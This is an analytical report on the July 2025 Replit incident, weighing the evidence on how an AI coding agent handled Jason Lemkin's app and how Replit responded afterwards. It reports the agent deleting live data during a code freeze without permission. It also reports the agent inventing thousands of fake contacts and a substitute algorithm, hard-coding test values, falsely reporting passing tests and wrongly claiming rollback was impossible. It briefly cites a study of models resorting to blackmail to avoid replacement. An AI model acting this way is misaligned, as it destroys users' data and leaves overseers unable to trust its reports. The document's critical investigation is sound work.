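heise and TechIssuesToday's *AI tool deleted production database without permission* name the same command. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) calls it "a database push command that wiped everything". All of these reports depend on Lemkin's screenshots, so together they amount to one witness, and that witness is the agent. Hackaday also wrote on 23 July that Replit had no rollback feature, days after Lemkin had announced that the rollback worked, so it does not seem to have checked the agent's statements.

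npm is a standard tool for managing projects written in JavaScript, and `npm run db:push` starts whatever script a project has stored under the name `db:push`. In projects that use Drizzle, a library for defining database tables in code, this script conventionally performs a schema push. Lemkin's own script is not public, but the agent's mention of Drizzle makes a schema push the natural reading.

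A schema push compares the tables defined in the project's code with those in the database, then generates and runs the commands needed to make the database match the code. Professional teams usually write such commands to a migration file first, so that a colleague can read them before anyone runs them. A push skips the file, which saves time on a test database but is risky on a live one.

Solozobov (2026) names a different command in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, calling the case the "Replit DROP DATABASE incident". `DROP DATABASE` removes an entire database, including its tables. Solozobov describes his account as a "public-record reconstruction" and takes his facts from the OECD entry, whose AI-generated summary mentions a deleted database but no command. The screenshots are also evidence against `DROP DATABASE`, because the app would have had no database to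 connect to after that command, and the agent's queries would have produced errors instead of empty results. Solozobov's label is best read as shorthand for the loss.

### How a push can erase rows

Lemkin's real schema is not public, so this example is invented except for the row counts, which the agent reported. A database has two tables, `companies` with 1,196 rows and `executives` with 1,206 rows. Each row in `executives` refers to the company where that executive works. The agent edits the table definitions in the code and then runs a push.

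| Edit to the code | What the push may run | Companies left | Executives left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1,196 | 1,206 |
| Add an optional phone number for executives | `ALTER TABLE executives ADD COLUMN phone text;` | 1,196 | 1,206 |
| Rename `executives` to `vps` | `DROP TABLE executives;` then `CREATE TABLE vps (...);` | 1,196 | 0 |
| Add a required industry for companies | `TRUNCATE companies CASCADE;` then `ALTER TABLE companies ADD COLUMN industry text NOT NULL;` | 0 | 0 |

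Renaming a table is dangerous because the tool compares only the current code and the current database. It finds one table that exists only in the database and another that is defined only in the code. Unless someone confirms that they are the same table, the tool can delete the old one and create an empty one under the new name.

Making industry a required column causes a different problem. Every row must then have a value, but the 1,196 existing companies have no industry, so the database rejects the change while those rows are there. A push tool can get around this by first emptying the table with `TRUNCATE`. Adding `CASCADE` also empties every table that refers to `companies`, including the one that holds the executives. One small edit can therefore delete the data in both tables while leaving the schema in place.

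Replit's current documentation lists renamed tables and required fields without default values among the changes that need care when publishing an app, mainly because they can break the app's code. Push tools generally require confirmation before deleting rows, but many have an option to skip this step. The published screenshots do not make clear whether Drizzle displayed a confirmation prompt and, if so, how the agent responded. Lemkin and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages that day, so they may well have changed the tables behind those pages, but no account mentions this.

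### Whether the push emptied the tables

The agent's confession does not fit this mechanism well. If Drizzle really printed "No changes detected", the code and the database already matched, so the push deleted nothing. The agent also wrote that the database looked empty before it ran the command, which, read literally, means the data was already gone.

Most of the coverage did not address why the agent's queries returned no data before the deletion. BGR's *AI 'Vibe Coding' Agent Deleted An Entire Database Because It Panicked* describes the agent getting empty results, panicking and running a destructive command, but does not explain the empty results. Gil wrote more carefully of "what looked like an empty database".

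The tables may still have been full at that point, since a query can return nothing from a full table. For example, if the app asks for executives whose status is "active" and the database stores the word as "Active", the query returns none of the 1,206 rows. On this explanation, the agent took the empty result to mean that the database was empty, and its push then deleted the data. Kicevski (2025), in *AI Coding Tool Deleted Entire Live Database During Code Freeze*, reports from the screenshots that the agent had dropped all the production tables and replaced them with empty ones, which is what a push does when it recreates a table. But in that case, "No changes detected" must have been false or have come from an earlier comparison.

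Alternatively, the agent may have emptied the tables earlier, perhaps with a previous push, so the command it later blamed would have had nothing left to change. This fits Lemkin's first angry post, in which he suspected Replit had deleted the database between his sessions. It also fits the agent's admission, reported by Tom's Hardware, that it had run database "commands", plural.

An automated test could also have caused the loss, though no source connects a particular test to it. Tests often clear a database before they start so that every run begins from the same state, a routine step when the database holds only test records. TechIssuesToday reports that unit tests gave odd results when Lemkin logged back in, and he later found that Replit could not guarantee that a unit test would leave a database intact.

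An earlier deletion, by a push or a test, seems slightly more likely than the agent's version. It fits both the empty database and Drizzle's message, and it requires only that the agent was wrong about the cause. The evidence is weak, though, because all the details come from an agent that had been inventing test results that day. Neon's record of database changes, which made the rollback possible, should have shown when the rows disappeared, but neither Neon nor Replit has published it.

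### The confession as evidence

Lemkin had already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze in his question to the agent. In TechIssuesToday's transcription, the agent answered that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze", repeating his question almost word for word. A language model is likely to produce a full confession after such an accusation, whether or not the confession is accurate.

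The phrase "panicked instead of thinking" is even weaker evidence. When someone asks a model why it ran a command, it writes an explanation from the text of the conversation, including any commands and results still in it. It has no separate record of its past motives. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware report, edzieba, suggested that the model had drawn on the many excuses for failure in its training text and produced a plausible one. The comment cites no source, but it fits how these models work. The conversation might show that the agent queried an empty table and then ran a push, but it could not show that the agent panicked.

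The score of 95 out of 100 measures very little. Lemkin asked for the number but is not known to have defined the scale, and he had his data back within about a day. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model can describe its own capabilities differently each time it is asked the same question. A second request for a score could easily have produced a different number.

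The parts of the agent's confession that can be checked tended to be exaggerated. It described an eight-day-old app as months of work, and it wrote that it had destroyed every version of a database that Lemkin then restored. PCMag quoted the agent as admitting it had deleted the entire "codebase", while TechIssuesToday has "database". PCMag's version is probably the original, since a writer is more likely to correct "codebase" to "database" than the reverse. If so, the agent also confessed to deleting code that, as far as anyone has reported, was still there. According to Kicevski, the agent also said that the system was completely down and users could not reach it, although Lemkin described the project as a demo app.

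Lemkin's angry questions probably made this worse. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked for a grovelling apology letter, and argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea. The questions did get the agent to name a command, the most useful detail in the screenshots, but they also make it hard to tell what the agent had found in the conversation from what it wrote to match Lemkin's anger.

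Better logging might not have explained why the agent deleted the data either. Solozobov examined how much of an agent's decision an investigator could reconstruct from the records of six widely used agent systems. Between 42.9 and 85.7 per cent of the required information was complete, depending on the system, and the records generally had gaps in the reasoning behind the action. The study was a small pilot, with one prepared example per system and one person classifying the results, but it suggests that a full log of Lemkin's session could have shown which command the agent ran and when, without explaining why the model chose it.

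### Masad's account and the links it supports

In a post on 20 July, Masad wrote that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database". He named the agent as responsible and indicated that it reached live data from the development side, but he did not mention the empty queries, the push or the panic. His remedy was to separate the development and production databases automatically, to prevent such a loss "categorically", so he evidently saw the missing separation as the main fault. He also promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", as NDTV quotes him, so he was not yet claiming to know the details.

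Fast Company then published an interview with Masad. According to its opening paragraphs, reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin built the app entirely on Replit and used Replit's database, so the agent is unlikely to have reached the contacts through an outside database that he had connected himself. The same paragraphs deny that this was a catastrophic software failure and warn that vibe coders may misunderstand what agents can do. Briefly's *Replit CEO*, a summary of the interview, repeats the agent's confession that it panicked and made a "catastrophic error in judgment". Neither text reports Masad giving a technical cause, so his post remains the better source for his view.

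| Link in the chain | Support apart from the agent's words |
|---|---|
| Building and live use shared one database | Strong: Replit's announcement, SaaStr, heise |
| The agent could change live records while building | Strong: Masad's post, SaaStr |
| The agent deleted live data | Strong: Masad's post |
| The database looked empty before the command | Weak: Lemkin's suspicion of a deletion between sessions |
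| The agent ran `npm run db:push` | None published |
| The push removed the rows | None, and "No changes detected" counts against it |
| The agent panicked | None, and a log could not show it |

Lemkin told Fortune that he should not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database", because he would have found that it was wrong. He probably meant the agent's claim that the data was gone for good, since he had needed a rollback to recover it and Masad had confirmed the deletion by then. Taken literally, the remark would mean that the agent never deleted anything, which would undermine the third link.

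SaaStr concluded that separate databases would have prevented the loss. That holds whether a push or a test deleted the rows, as long as the workspace has no login to the live database.

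## The invented records and false test results

Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's contacts, but they would not have made the agent's reports accurate. The agent invented most of its false people, reports and test results in the days before the deletion, although much of the coverage presents them as an attempt to hide it.

### The substitute algorithm, the tests and the apology

Gil gives the earliest date for the fabrications, reporting that by Day 4 (13 July) the agent had written fake reports, added people who did not exist and built "a parallel, fake algorithm" that made the system appear to work. Gil doesn't say which feature the algorithm imitated. The most likely candidate is the matching of founders with VPs, because it was the core of the app and Lemkin could never tell whether it worked.

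Nobody has published the code, but a substitute of this kind is easy to write. The program could give each pair of founder and candidate a random score between 70 and 95 instead of comparing the founder's needs with the candidate's record. The page would then show each founder a ranked list that looked finished but meant nothing. Programmers often write such stand-ins so that they can work on a page before the real calculation exists, and they mark them in the code for later replacement. A mark like that would not have helped Lemkin, who did not read code and needed the agent to tell him in plain English.

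The problems with the tests emerged later in the week. A unit test of the matching feature might give the program a founder who needs a head of sales, one sales candidate and one finance candidate, then check that the sales candidate comes first. If the agent makes the program always put that candidate first, the test passes but other founders get useless answers. The agent may have done this with the fixed values it admitted to on Day 7, though no published account shows where it put them.

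In his angry Day 8 post, which TechTarget quotes, Lemkin also wrote that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues". Talk of a cover-up probably began with this post, but he was complaining about hidden bugs and had not yet reported any deletion.

The apology email also dates from Day 8. Tom's Hardware places it before Lemkin found that his data was gone, so it must have concerned the earlier inventions. In a post that Athrappully quotes, Lemkin complained about the half-truths and said that the agent "hid the worst facts in the first apology letter". The word "first" implies that the agent wrote at least one more. The first letter's text is not public, so Lemkin is the only source for what it left out.

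One false report dates from the time of the deletion. In his thread of 18 July, Lemkin wrote that the agent had "lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed". He found this out when the app's batch processing, which handles many records in one run, failed and he pressed the agent to explain.

### The 4,000 people who did not exist

The best-known invention is harder to date. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that Lemkin described a 4,000-record database full of fictional people in a video on LinkedIn. The story is also often credited to the podcast 20VC (The Twenty Minute VC), where he is a regular guest.

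20VC released two episodes with Lemkin around the time of the deletion. *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025) appeared on 17 July, hours before the deletion. *How Do All Providers Deal with Anthropic Dependency Risk* (2025) followed on 24 July, too late to be the source, because Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users, and lies* (2025) had already reported the 4,000 people on 21 July. So if Lemkin first told the story on the podcast, he told it before the deletion.

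His words in the LinkedIn video fit the earlier date too. If he worked eleven hours a day, as SaaStr's figures imply, he would have reached the 80 hours he mentioned around Day 7, and "all weekend" would mean 12 and 13 July. He also said that AI safety had become "more visceral" to him, and the 17 July episode has a chapter on OpenAI delaying a model launch for safety. The video may be a clip from that episode, though neither outlet says so.

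The strongest reason for the earlier date is that neither The Register nor Cybernews quotes anything from the video about a deleted database. A man explaining why AI safety suddenly worried him would hardly have left out the loss of all his data if it had already happened.

The calendar week that ended on 13 July included only four days of the project, so 80 hours that week would mean 20 hours a day. Lemkin was either using "last week" loosely, for the previous seven days, or speaking after the deletion about the week of 14 July. The first seems more likely, given the other evidence. The agent probably made up the 4,000 people on or around the weekend of 12 and 13 July, four or five days before it deleted the real contacts.

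The eleven warnings in capital letters come from the same video, so what they referred to also depends on its date. Cybernews quotes Lemkin as saying, "I never asked to do this, and it did it on its own." If he recorded the video before the deletion, the warnings were about invented data or unwanted changes in the first week, not the freeze.

Where the agent stored the records of the 4,000 invented people is unknown. If its count of 1,206 executives is right, the executives table cannot have held all of them at the time of the deletion. Lemkin may have had them removed by then, or the agent may have kept them in a separate table. In one message that Athrappully quotes, the agent called the lost data "your authentic SaaStr professional network". The word "authentic" would make sense if Lemkin had spent days insisting on the difference between real and invented contacts.

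| What the agent produced | Date | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reports, invented people, substitute algorithm | By 13 July (Day 4) | Gil |
| 4,000 fictional people | Probably 12 to 13 July | Lemkin's remarks and the podcast's release date |
| Fixed values in test results | By 16 July (Day 7) | The agent's admission, dated by Gil |
| More fake data and reports, false account of a unit test | 17 July (Day 8) | Lemkin's post in TechTarget |
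| Apology email | 17 July (Day 8) | Tom's Hardware |
| Report that tests had passed | Around the deletion | Lemkin's thread of 18 July in Athrappully |

### The cover-up story

TechSpot and Runtime correctly place the fake data before the deletion. According to the OECD entry's machine-written summary, however, the agent deleted the database and then fabricated data "to cover up the error". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) likewise reports that the agent tried to hide the incident with invented reports and user data. The Cybernews headline lists the deletion first, the 4,000 users second and lies "to cover its tracks" last. Gil's subheading also alleges a cover-up, although his article dates the invented people to Day 4.

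No first-hand source supports the claim that the agent created the 4,000 people to hide the deletion. Neither Lemkin's published posts nor Masad's reply includes it. Lemkin also found his tables empty, which counts against the claim because an agent hiding the loss behind invented contacts would have filled them.

Lemkin himself made a narrower version of the charge on 18 July, when he wrote that the agent had deleted the database and, "Possibly worse, it hid and lied about it." He seems to have based this on the report of passing tests, although Athrappully shortened the posts and the connection between the two remarks is uncertain. The report may have misled him without being false, because the matching test described above supplies its own founder and candidates and would pass whether the database held 1,206 executives or none.

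Lemkin later added that agents hide what they have done and "use passive voice like it did with me". This fits the agent's first message, in which it wrote that the database "appears empty" without stating who had emptied it. The wording could have been an attempt to hide the deletion, but a model that had just queried an empty table and had not connected the result with any earlier command might have written the same thing. When Lemkin asked directly, the agent confessed at once. It also told him that the data was beyond recovery, which made the loss look worse than it was and so seems unlikely to have been an attempt to conceal it.

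### How an agent comes to invent people and results

Suppose a user asks for a page where founders can search a list of VPs. The agent writes the page, opens it and finds it blank because nobody has loaded any contacts. The user wants to see a working page, and the agent may not have access to the real contacts. But it can write a short script that combines 40 first names with 100 surnames and adds a job title to each, which produces 4,000 different people within seconds. This takes no more work than inventing 40 people, so the large number need not mean an elaborate fraud.

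Developers routinely fill unfinished apps with sample people, normally in a development database. Replit used a single database for development and production, so sample data could overwrite real contacts.

False reports of success have a different cause. When the agent finishes a task, the model writes a summary for the user, generating it from the conversation like any other text. Nothing in the basic loop compares the summary with the results of the commands. Coding tasks very often end with a message saying that everything now works, so the model may well write one whether or not it has checked. Torsten Volk, an analyst at Enterprise Strategy Group, told TechTarget that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'". That describes the summary well when the agent has skipped testing, but it is a bit too simple as a description of an agent that can run a test and read the result.

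Training can add to the problem. Developers reward coding models when their programs pass tests, but a program with the expected answers written into it also passes. A model trained this way can learn to pass tests instead of doing the job, even if it has no intention of deceiving the user.

In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, the engineer Meiklejohn (2026) describes an agent that he had told to write tests for every new behaviour. It wrote them and set up a service to run them automatically on each change. It then merged its changes into the main code before the service had started, so no check had failed and the rule against merging after a failed check didn't apply. None of his 154 tests covered the app's core function. This is one man's experience with his own project, but he could check the agent's work in the project's records, which showed changes merged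 with no checks passed, whereas Lemkin found out only when something broke.

Lemkin blames pressure from repeated requests. In SaaStr's *Why Vibe Coding Is on Fire but Also Can't Be Trusted*, he says that Claude tries on the first request, begins to cheat on the second and makes things up on the third, so he advises starting a new conversation after three requests. The numbers are a rule of thumb from ten days of use, and he gives no counts to support them. The general idea is plausible, because each repeated request adds another demand for success to the text the model works from, usually without giving it a new way to succeed. He also makes a good point that business people are more likely to get hurt, because developers run one small test, see that the result is crazy and stop the agent, while business people don't know that they should.

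### "It lied on purpose"

In the LinkedIn video, Lemkin said of the agent, "It finally admitted it lied on purpose." His evidence that it lied deliberately is the agent's own admission, which is as weak as its claim to have panicked. The evidence that it invented records is much stronger, because Lemkin knew his own contacts and could tell when a person in the records did not exist.

His view softened within days. In the SaaStr article he still says that Claude lies, but he corrects himself: "it speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up." That is closer to confabulation (filling a gap with an invention and then treating it as true) than to deceit. SaaStr's *What They Don't Tell You About AI-Assisted Development* later called the agent a "Pathological Liar" but told readers that this was okay and that the agent would "hallucinate every day".

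Replit also reportedly blamed hallucination, the usual term for a model stating something false as if it were fact. The report comes from SFist, which doesn't link to a company statement, and the explanation covers only the claim that the data could not be restored. The nearest first-hand statement is a post in which Masad wrote that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Missing documentation might explain a wrong answer about Replit's restore function, but it can't explain 4,000 invented people. Replit has not publicly explained the invented people or the test results.

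Hallucination is a poor word for the invented records, because the agent had to write and run code to create them, which goes beyond making a false statement. To have lied on purpose, though, it would have had to intend for Lemkin to believe something that its own results contradicted. That is possible for a language model. TechTarget cites a June 2025 Anthropic report in which models resorted to blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Nothing published about Lemkin's project shows a comparable motive, and the ordinary explanation is enough for the sample people and the substitute algorithm. The false test results are harder to judge, because the agent could have checked what it was reporting.

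The session log could settle much of this. For a message saying that the tests had passed, the important entries are the ones just before it.

| What the log shows before the message | What the message was |
|---|---|
| The agent ran no test | A claim without any basis |
| The test passed because of fixed values | A correct report of a worthless test |
| The test failed | A false report, contradicted by a result the model had in front of it |

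Only the last case comes near Lemkin's accusation, and even there the model might have overlooked the failure in a long conversation. The reasoning the model wrote out at its most expensive setting would be stronger evidence. A mention of hiding a failed test from Lemkin would strongly support him, but the lack of one would prove less, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer. Leung and colleagues list prompts, memory, model version and tool calls among the records needed to reconstruct a loss caused by an AI system, and Replit was in the best position to keep them.

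Replit's engineers could also have restarted the agent many times from the same checkpoint, changing one condition at a time. If the agent invented people only when the real contacts were missing, it was filling a gap. If it reported success more often when it had reason to think Lemkin could not check, his reading would be much more plausible. Nobody has published such a test of his project.

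## The claim that rollback was impossible

The agent's claim that the data could not be restored is the easiest of its false statements to check, because Lemkin tested it and published the result. It could also have done the most lasting harm, since a customer who believed it for long enough would have lost the records permanently.

### What the agent told Lemkin

Lemkin wrote on X on 18 July that Replit had assured him its built-in rollback "did not support database rollbacks" and recovery was impossible in this case because it "had destroyed all database versions". In the same post, which LatestLY reproduces, he added that "Replit was wrong" (he meant the agent) and that the rollback had worked.

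The agent claimed that Replit's rollback did not cover an app's data, and that no earlier version of Lemkin's own database survived. Later retellings do not clearly separate the two claims. In SaaStr's account, the agent denied that a rollback function existed, while Fortune reports only that the agent said a rollback would not work in this scenario. Lemkin's post is the earliest and most specific version, so it is probably the closest to what the agent wrote.

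Lemkin could have believed the agent's claim for about a day at most, and perhaps for only a few hours. According to Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*, his first alarmed post came "just over a day" after one he had published on 16 July, which fits the night of 17 July. He announced the recovery on 18 July. It is less clear whether he was ever fully convinced. SaaStr wrote that the claim "nearly" persuaded its team that the data was gone, but Lemkin later told Fortune he regretted not challenging the agent, which suggests that he accepted its word at first.

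No published account explains why Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. Masad contacted him that morning, so someone at Replit may have suggested it, which would explain why Fast Company credited the company with the recovery. Or Lemkin may have tried it on his own because he thought it couldn't make things worse.

### What a checkpoint stored

According to a 2026 version of Replit's guide, each checkpoint contains the project's files and installed packages, the settings for running and publishing the app, the conversation with the agent, the agent's understanding of the project, and the database's schema and data. In May 2025, Soto described checkpoints that covered the code, the data and the agent's memory, so the list is a fair indication of what Lemkin's checkpoints contained.

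At each checkpoint, Replit saved the code as a commit, a snapshot of the files made with the version-tracking program Git. For the data, it needed only the time of the checkpoint, because it could look up that moment in Neon's record of changes. When the agent deleted the executives' data, it emptied the current tables, but the deletion was added to Neon's record as another change, and the earlier entries remained.

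The claim that every version of the database was gone was unlikely from the start. A command such as a schema push acts on the current tables, and Neon keeps the history outside them. To destroy the history, the agent would have needed control over the Neon project, and nothing published suggests that it had any. PocketOS lacked this protection because its backups were stored with the live data.

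Lemkin's last good data dated from 17 July, and Neon usually keeps seven days of history, so he had until about 24 July to restore it. SaaStr wrote that the agent's false information "nearly prevented data recovery". That slightly overstates the effect of a delay of less than a day, but the description would have been accurate if he had spent a week rebuilding the list by hand.

### What a rollback brought back and what it discarded

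The Stack quotes the quick-start guide's warning that a rollback discards "any database changes". The deletion is itself a database change, so a rollback restores the deleted records, but it also discards any useful changes made since the checkpoint. A customer who has just lost his data may misread the warning as another threat.

Suppose that a founder is building an app like Lemkin's. The times and numbers here are invented.

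| Time | Event | Executives in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | The agent finishes a search page and creates a checkpoint | 1,200 |
| 17:10 | The founder adds four executives | 1,204 |
| 17:40 | The founder corrects an old job title | 1,204 |
| 18:30 | The agent empties the table | 0 |
| 18:40 | The agent creates a checkpoint before attempting a repair | 0 |
| 19:00 | The founder adds three new executives | 3 |

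At 19:30 the founder rolls back to 16:00. The table again holds 1,200 executives, and the search page works. The four executives from 17:10 and the three from 19:00 are gone, the old job title is back, and the founder has to redo any code changes made since 16:00.

If the founder picks the 18:40 checkpoint because it is the most recent, the rollback restores an empty table. The risk is realistic because, according to Replit's guide, the agent creates checkpoints before critical fixes, among other times. The founder therefore needs to know roughly when the data disappeared. Lemkin could not be sure when his data disappeared, because the agent's account left open whether the tables were already empty before the command it blamed. Previewing each checkpoint would have shown him whether the records were there.

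Neon's record would also have allowed a more precise restore. A branch of the database at 18:29 would have contained all 1,204 executives and the corrected title, and the founder would have lost only the three contacts added at 19:00. Replit's current help page, *Data recovery*, describes this kind of restore for production databases, with seven days of history on the Core plan and 28 days on more expensive plans. The user then has to roll back the code separately.

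The rollback to 16:00 also resets the agent's memory, so the agent would have no record of emptying the table or apologising for it. Goedecke would count this as an advantage, because he thinks the best response to a serious mistake is to return to the point just before it and reword the request. But the agent would also lose any warning the founder gave it afterwards, and might empty the table again.

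If Lemkin's rollback worked as the quick-start guide described, it also removed the agent's confession from the project's active conversation. His screenshots would then be the main surviving copy outside Replit's own systems.

### Whether Lemkin lost anything for good

The contacts were almost certainly recovered. Lemkin announced that the rollback had worked and said so again in a later post, SaaStr wrote of its "eventual successful data recovery", and SFist reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. SaaStr does not name any record that it failed to recover. These sources are not fully independent, but Lemkin and Replit agree despite having opposite reasons to distort the story.

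Smaller losses are possible. The rollback would have erased anything Lemkin added or corrected between the checkpoint and the deletion, along with code from the same hours. He never mentioned such a loss, which is some evidence against a serious one, because he was publishing his complaints about Replit almost hourly. However, nobody has published a count of the rows after the restore, so the evidence better supports the claim that the data came back than the claim that every record did.

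Lemkin's restore succeeded, but the function may not have worked for everyone. In *Lost of database records*, an undated thread on Replit's user forum, a customer describes losing every record in his only database on a Sunday evening. He tried to restore it from the seven days of history but received an error message. By Friday he was still waiting for support, and the history was about to expire. This is one unverified complaint, and the agent's blanket claim would have been no more accurate in his case, since the history existed. But it shows why a customer in this position should try a restore at once.

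### How the agent could be wrong about its own platform

A language model's only information about the product it runs in comes from its training and the text it is given. If neither contains the answer, the model usually produces one anyway, in the same confident tone.

The agent probably did not learn from its training that rollback was possible. Replit launched App History in mid-May 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May, so Anthropic must have collected most or all of their training text before the feature existed. That text would mainly describe the usual arrangement, in which a tool such as Git restores code but not the database. The agent's statement was quite reasonable as a guess about an unfamiliar system.

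In *How can I rollback to a checkpoint from a chat session*, a forum thread that seems to date from early 2025, a user already explains that a rollback is "just a git commit with some fanciness tying it into the database". But one informal remark would have had little weight in training. Even Replit's official announcement, in the release notes *May 16, 2025* (2025), was vague. It presented "time travel" as a way to "recover from missteps" and did not mention that the feature covered data.

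The agent probably could not have corrected its guess from within the session. It could query the database, but a query returns only the current rows, not Neon's history. An agent that found empty tables could easily have written that every version was destroyed. The rollback was a control in the user's interface, and no account suggests that the agent could operate it or tried to.

The agent's earlier messages may also have contributed to the error. Goedecke argues that a model's previous messages strongly influence its next one, so a model that has visibly failed becomes more likely to continue as an incompetent assistant. By his reasoning, an agent that had just confessed to a catastrophe would be more likely to describe the loss as total. He gives no experimental evidence for this, and the missing information would be enough to explain the error.

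Fortune reports that recovering the data led Lemkin to think the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr listed the claim under "AI Deception and Hallucination" and also wrote that the agent lacked the documentation. Masad blamed the missing documentation and promised to make the agent search it, which would do little if the agent had known the truth and hidden it. His phrase "proper internal docs" is slightly odd because the public quick-start guide already had the answer.

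An agent needs to read the documentation when it is asked about rollback, because the answer can change. Replit has since changed its rollback to leave the database alone by default, so the agent's claim would be nearly correct today. A model that learned the July 2025 rules in training would now make the opposite mistake and promise a customer that rolling back the app would recover his live data.

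### The Stack's criticism and the reply to it

The Stack wondered whether Lemkin was "gullible enough that he takes the outputs of a probabilistic model as gospel" without reading the manual. It also suggested that he might be stupid or want attention, but did not settle on an explanation. The main criticism is fair, because the guide was public, Lemkin had spent the previous day complaining that the agent was lying to him, and a preview would have taken a few clicks. He largely conceded the point to Fortune.

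The Stack unfairly wrote of Lemkin's "blithe acceptance" of the agent's claim. Its article quotes Masad's reply of 20 July, and by then Lemkin had already tried the rollback and told his followers that the agent was wrong.

The manual was also less clear than The Stack suggested. The quoted passage ends with the sentence "The rollback affects your entire development environment." Lemkin did not know that what he called his production database was also the development one, so a careful reader in his position could have concluded that the rollback would restore only test data. The manual was correct about his project, but only someone who knew the database was shared could have been sure of that.

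More importantly, the agent was the product's interface. Lemkin built everything through it, and Replit advertised in its May 2025 release notes that users could ask the agent to add a database and concentrate on their app while "Agent handles the database details". A customer who has been told to leave the database to the agent will naturally ask the agent whether the database can be restored. In a later post quoted by The Register, Lemkin wrote of "Replit itself telling me" that a rollback would not work. He treated the answer as the company's, and Masad's fix implies that Replit also expected customers to ask the agent such questions.

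This reply is a convincing argument that Replit was responsible for the wrong answer. Replit chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and knew how its own restore function worked, so it was far better placed than Lemkin to prevent the error. The reply is less convincing as a defence of relying on the answer, because someone who is told that all his data is gone has good reason to check with a second source, particularly when the first has been inventing test results all week. SaaStr reached much the same view and advised companies to keep backup and recovery procedures "that don't rely on AI system knowledge".

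## Replit's response and its separation of development from live data

In his post of 20 July 2025, Masad promised separate databases, staging environments, a one-click restore, documentation for the agent and a planning-only mode. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit delivered most of the product changes within about ten weeks, though some were weaker than the post implied. It has not publicly settled either promise to Lemkin.

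### Masad's promises and their fulfilment

Masad wrote that Replit had "started rolling out" separate databases over the weekend. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a third-party digest of Replit's blog, dates the announcement to Monday 21 July. Few companies could build this in one weekend, which also suggests that Replit had started the work before Lemkin lost his data.

The release was a beta for new apps only. In *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, Replit promised to move existing apps later, with no action needed from their owners. AI Pulse Trends' *A Safer Way to Vibe Code* (2025), an anonymous blog post from the same days, expected the new databases to reach all users within weeks. The 21 July release would not yet have protected Lemkin's app, which already existed. SaaStr wrote that the new system would have kept his executive records out of the agent's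 reach, but this would be true only once Replit had moved his app. Fortune's 23 July report that Replit had "implemented new safeguards" was also slightly premature, since the release did not yet cover existing apps.

Replit has not announced when it finished moving the older apps, and the process was less automatic than it had promised. Its help page *Create production database when publishing* explains how owners of apps that still have their original Neon database can create the second database themselves.

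A staging environment is a full copy of a running app where a team tests a release before users see it. NDTV reported that Masad's team was working on one too, but none of the seven Replit posts that Plushcap lists for July announces it. Replit now offers a similar feature called publish previews, which are temporary, isolated copies of the live app and its data. An owner can test one release in a preview, but it is not a permanent third environment where colleagues could try out a feature for a month.

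Masad described the one-click restore as something Replit already had, and Lemkin had used it two days earlier. Plushcap's summary of a Replit post from 29 July nevertheless lists checkpoints and rollback as new features, although App History dated from May. Masad said the restore covered the "entire project state", but this is no longer true of a published app. Its owner now restores the live data and the code separately and, according to Replit's *Production Databases*, has to publish again to bring back the old code. The extra work is reasonable because restoring the code no longer accidentally discards customers' recent entries.

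By 29 July Replit had also announced that the agent was better at consulting the company's documentation before answering. SaaStr wrote that the agent would "presumably" now describe the recovery options correctly, but nobody has published a test of how the improved agent answers when asked whether a deleted database can be restored.

The planning-only mode took longest to release and was still only planned on 29 July. PulseAugur reproduces, without a date, the opening of Replit's later announcement, *Introducing Plan Mode*, which describes a space for ideas and task lists "without initiating any changes to your codebase". The best evidence for the release date is a report on Plan Mode dated 1 October 2025, which appears in a list of related articles beside a piece by Sawers (2026) on the website of the software company Tessl. Replit therefore probably released the mode in August or September.

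Plan Mode should let a user like Lemkin ask questions during a freeze, but it is not itself a freeze, since Replit kept the ordinary mode, now called Build mode, as the default. The announcement's opening mentions code but not data, and it does not explain how the restriction works. Replit could withhold the tools that change files, so that the model cannot break the rule, or it could only instruct the model not to use them, which would repeat the weakness of Lemkin's freeze.

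Neither Masad nor Lemkin is known to have confirmed that Replit paid the refund, or how much it was. According to Plushcap's digest, Replit did issue refunds and credits for a billing error on 11 July, the day after Lemkin started, that affected about 6 per cent of paying users. The company had recently begun to charge by the amount of work the agent did, so Lemkin may have been charged for the commands that deleted his data.

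Masad did not promise to publish the postmortem, and Replit does not appear to have done so. The nearest thing is Replit's 589-word post of 29 July, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. According to Plushcap, it mentions Lemkin's loss as the kind of problem that the new features should prevent. Plushcap mentions no reconstruction of the night of 17 July, and a post that short about several features has little room for one. Athrappully asked Replit for comment but had received no answer when his article appeared on 23 July. Replit may have investigated internally, but no results are public.

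| Promise | What Replit did | When | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Beta for new apps, older apps later | 21 July 2025 | When Replit finished moving older apps |
| Staging environments | Temporary previews of a release | In the documentation by June 2026 | Whether a permanent staging environment will follow |
| One-click restore | Kept the existing function, later added a separate restore for live data | Existing function: May 2025 | How reliably it works for other customers |
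| Documentation for the agent | Made the agent consult it before answering | By 29 July 2025 | Whether the agent's answers improved |
| Planning-only mode | Plan Mode | Between 29 July and about 1 October 2025 | Whether a technical lock enforces it |
| Refund | None publicly confirmed | – | Whether Replit paid, and how much |
| Postmortem | A short post about new features | 29 July 2025 | Whether Replit completed an internal one |

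### Lemkin's verdict

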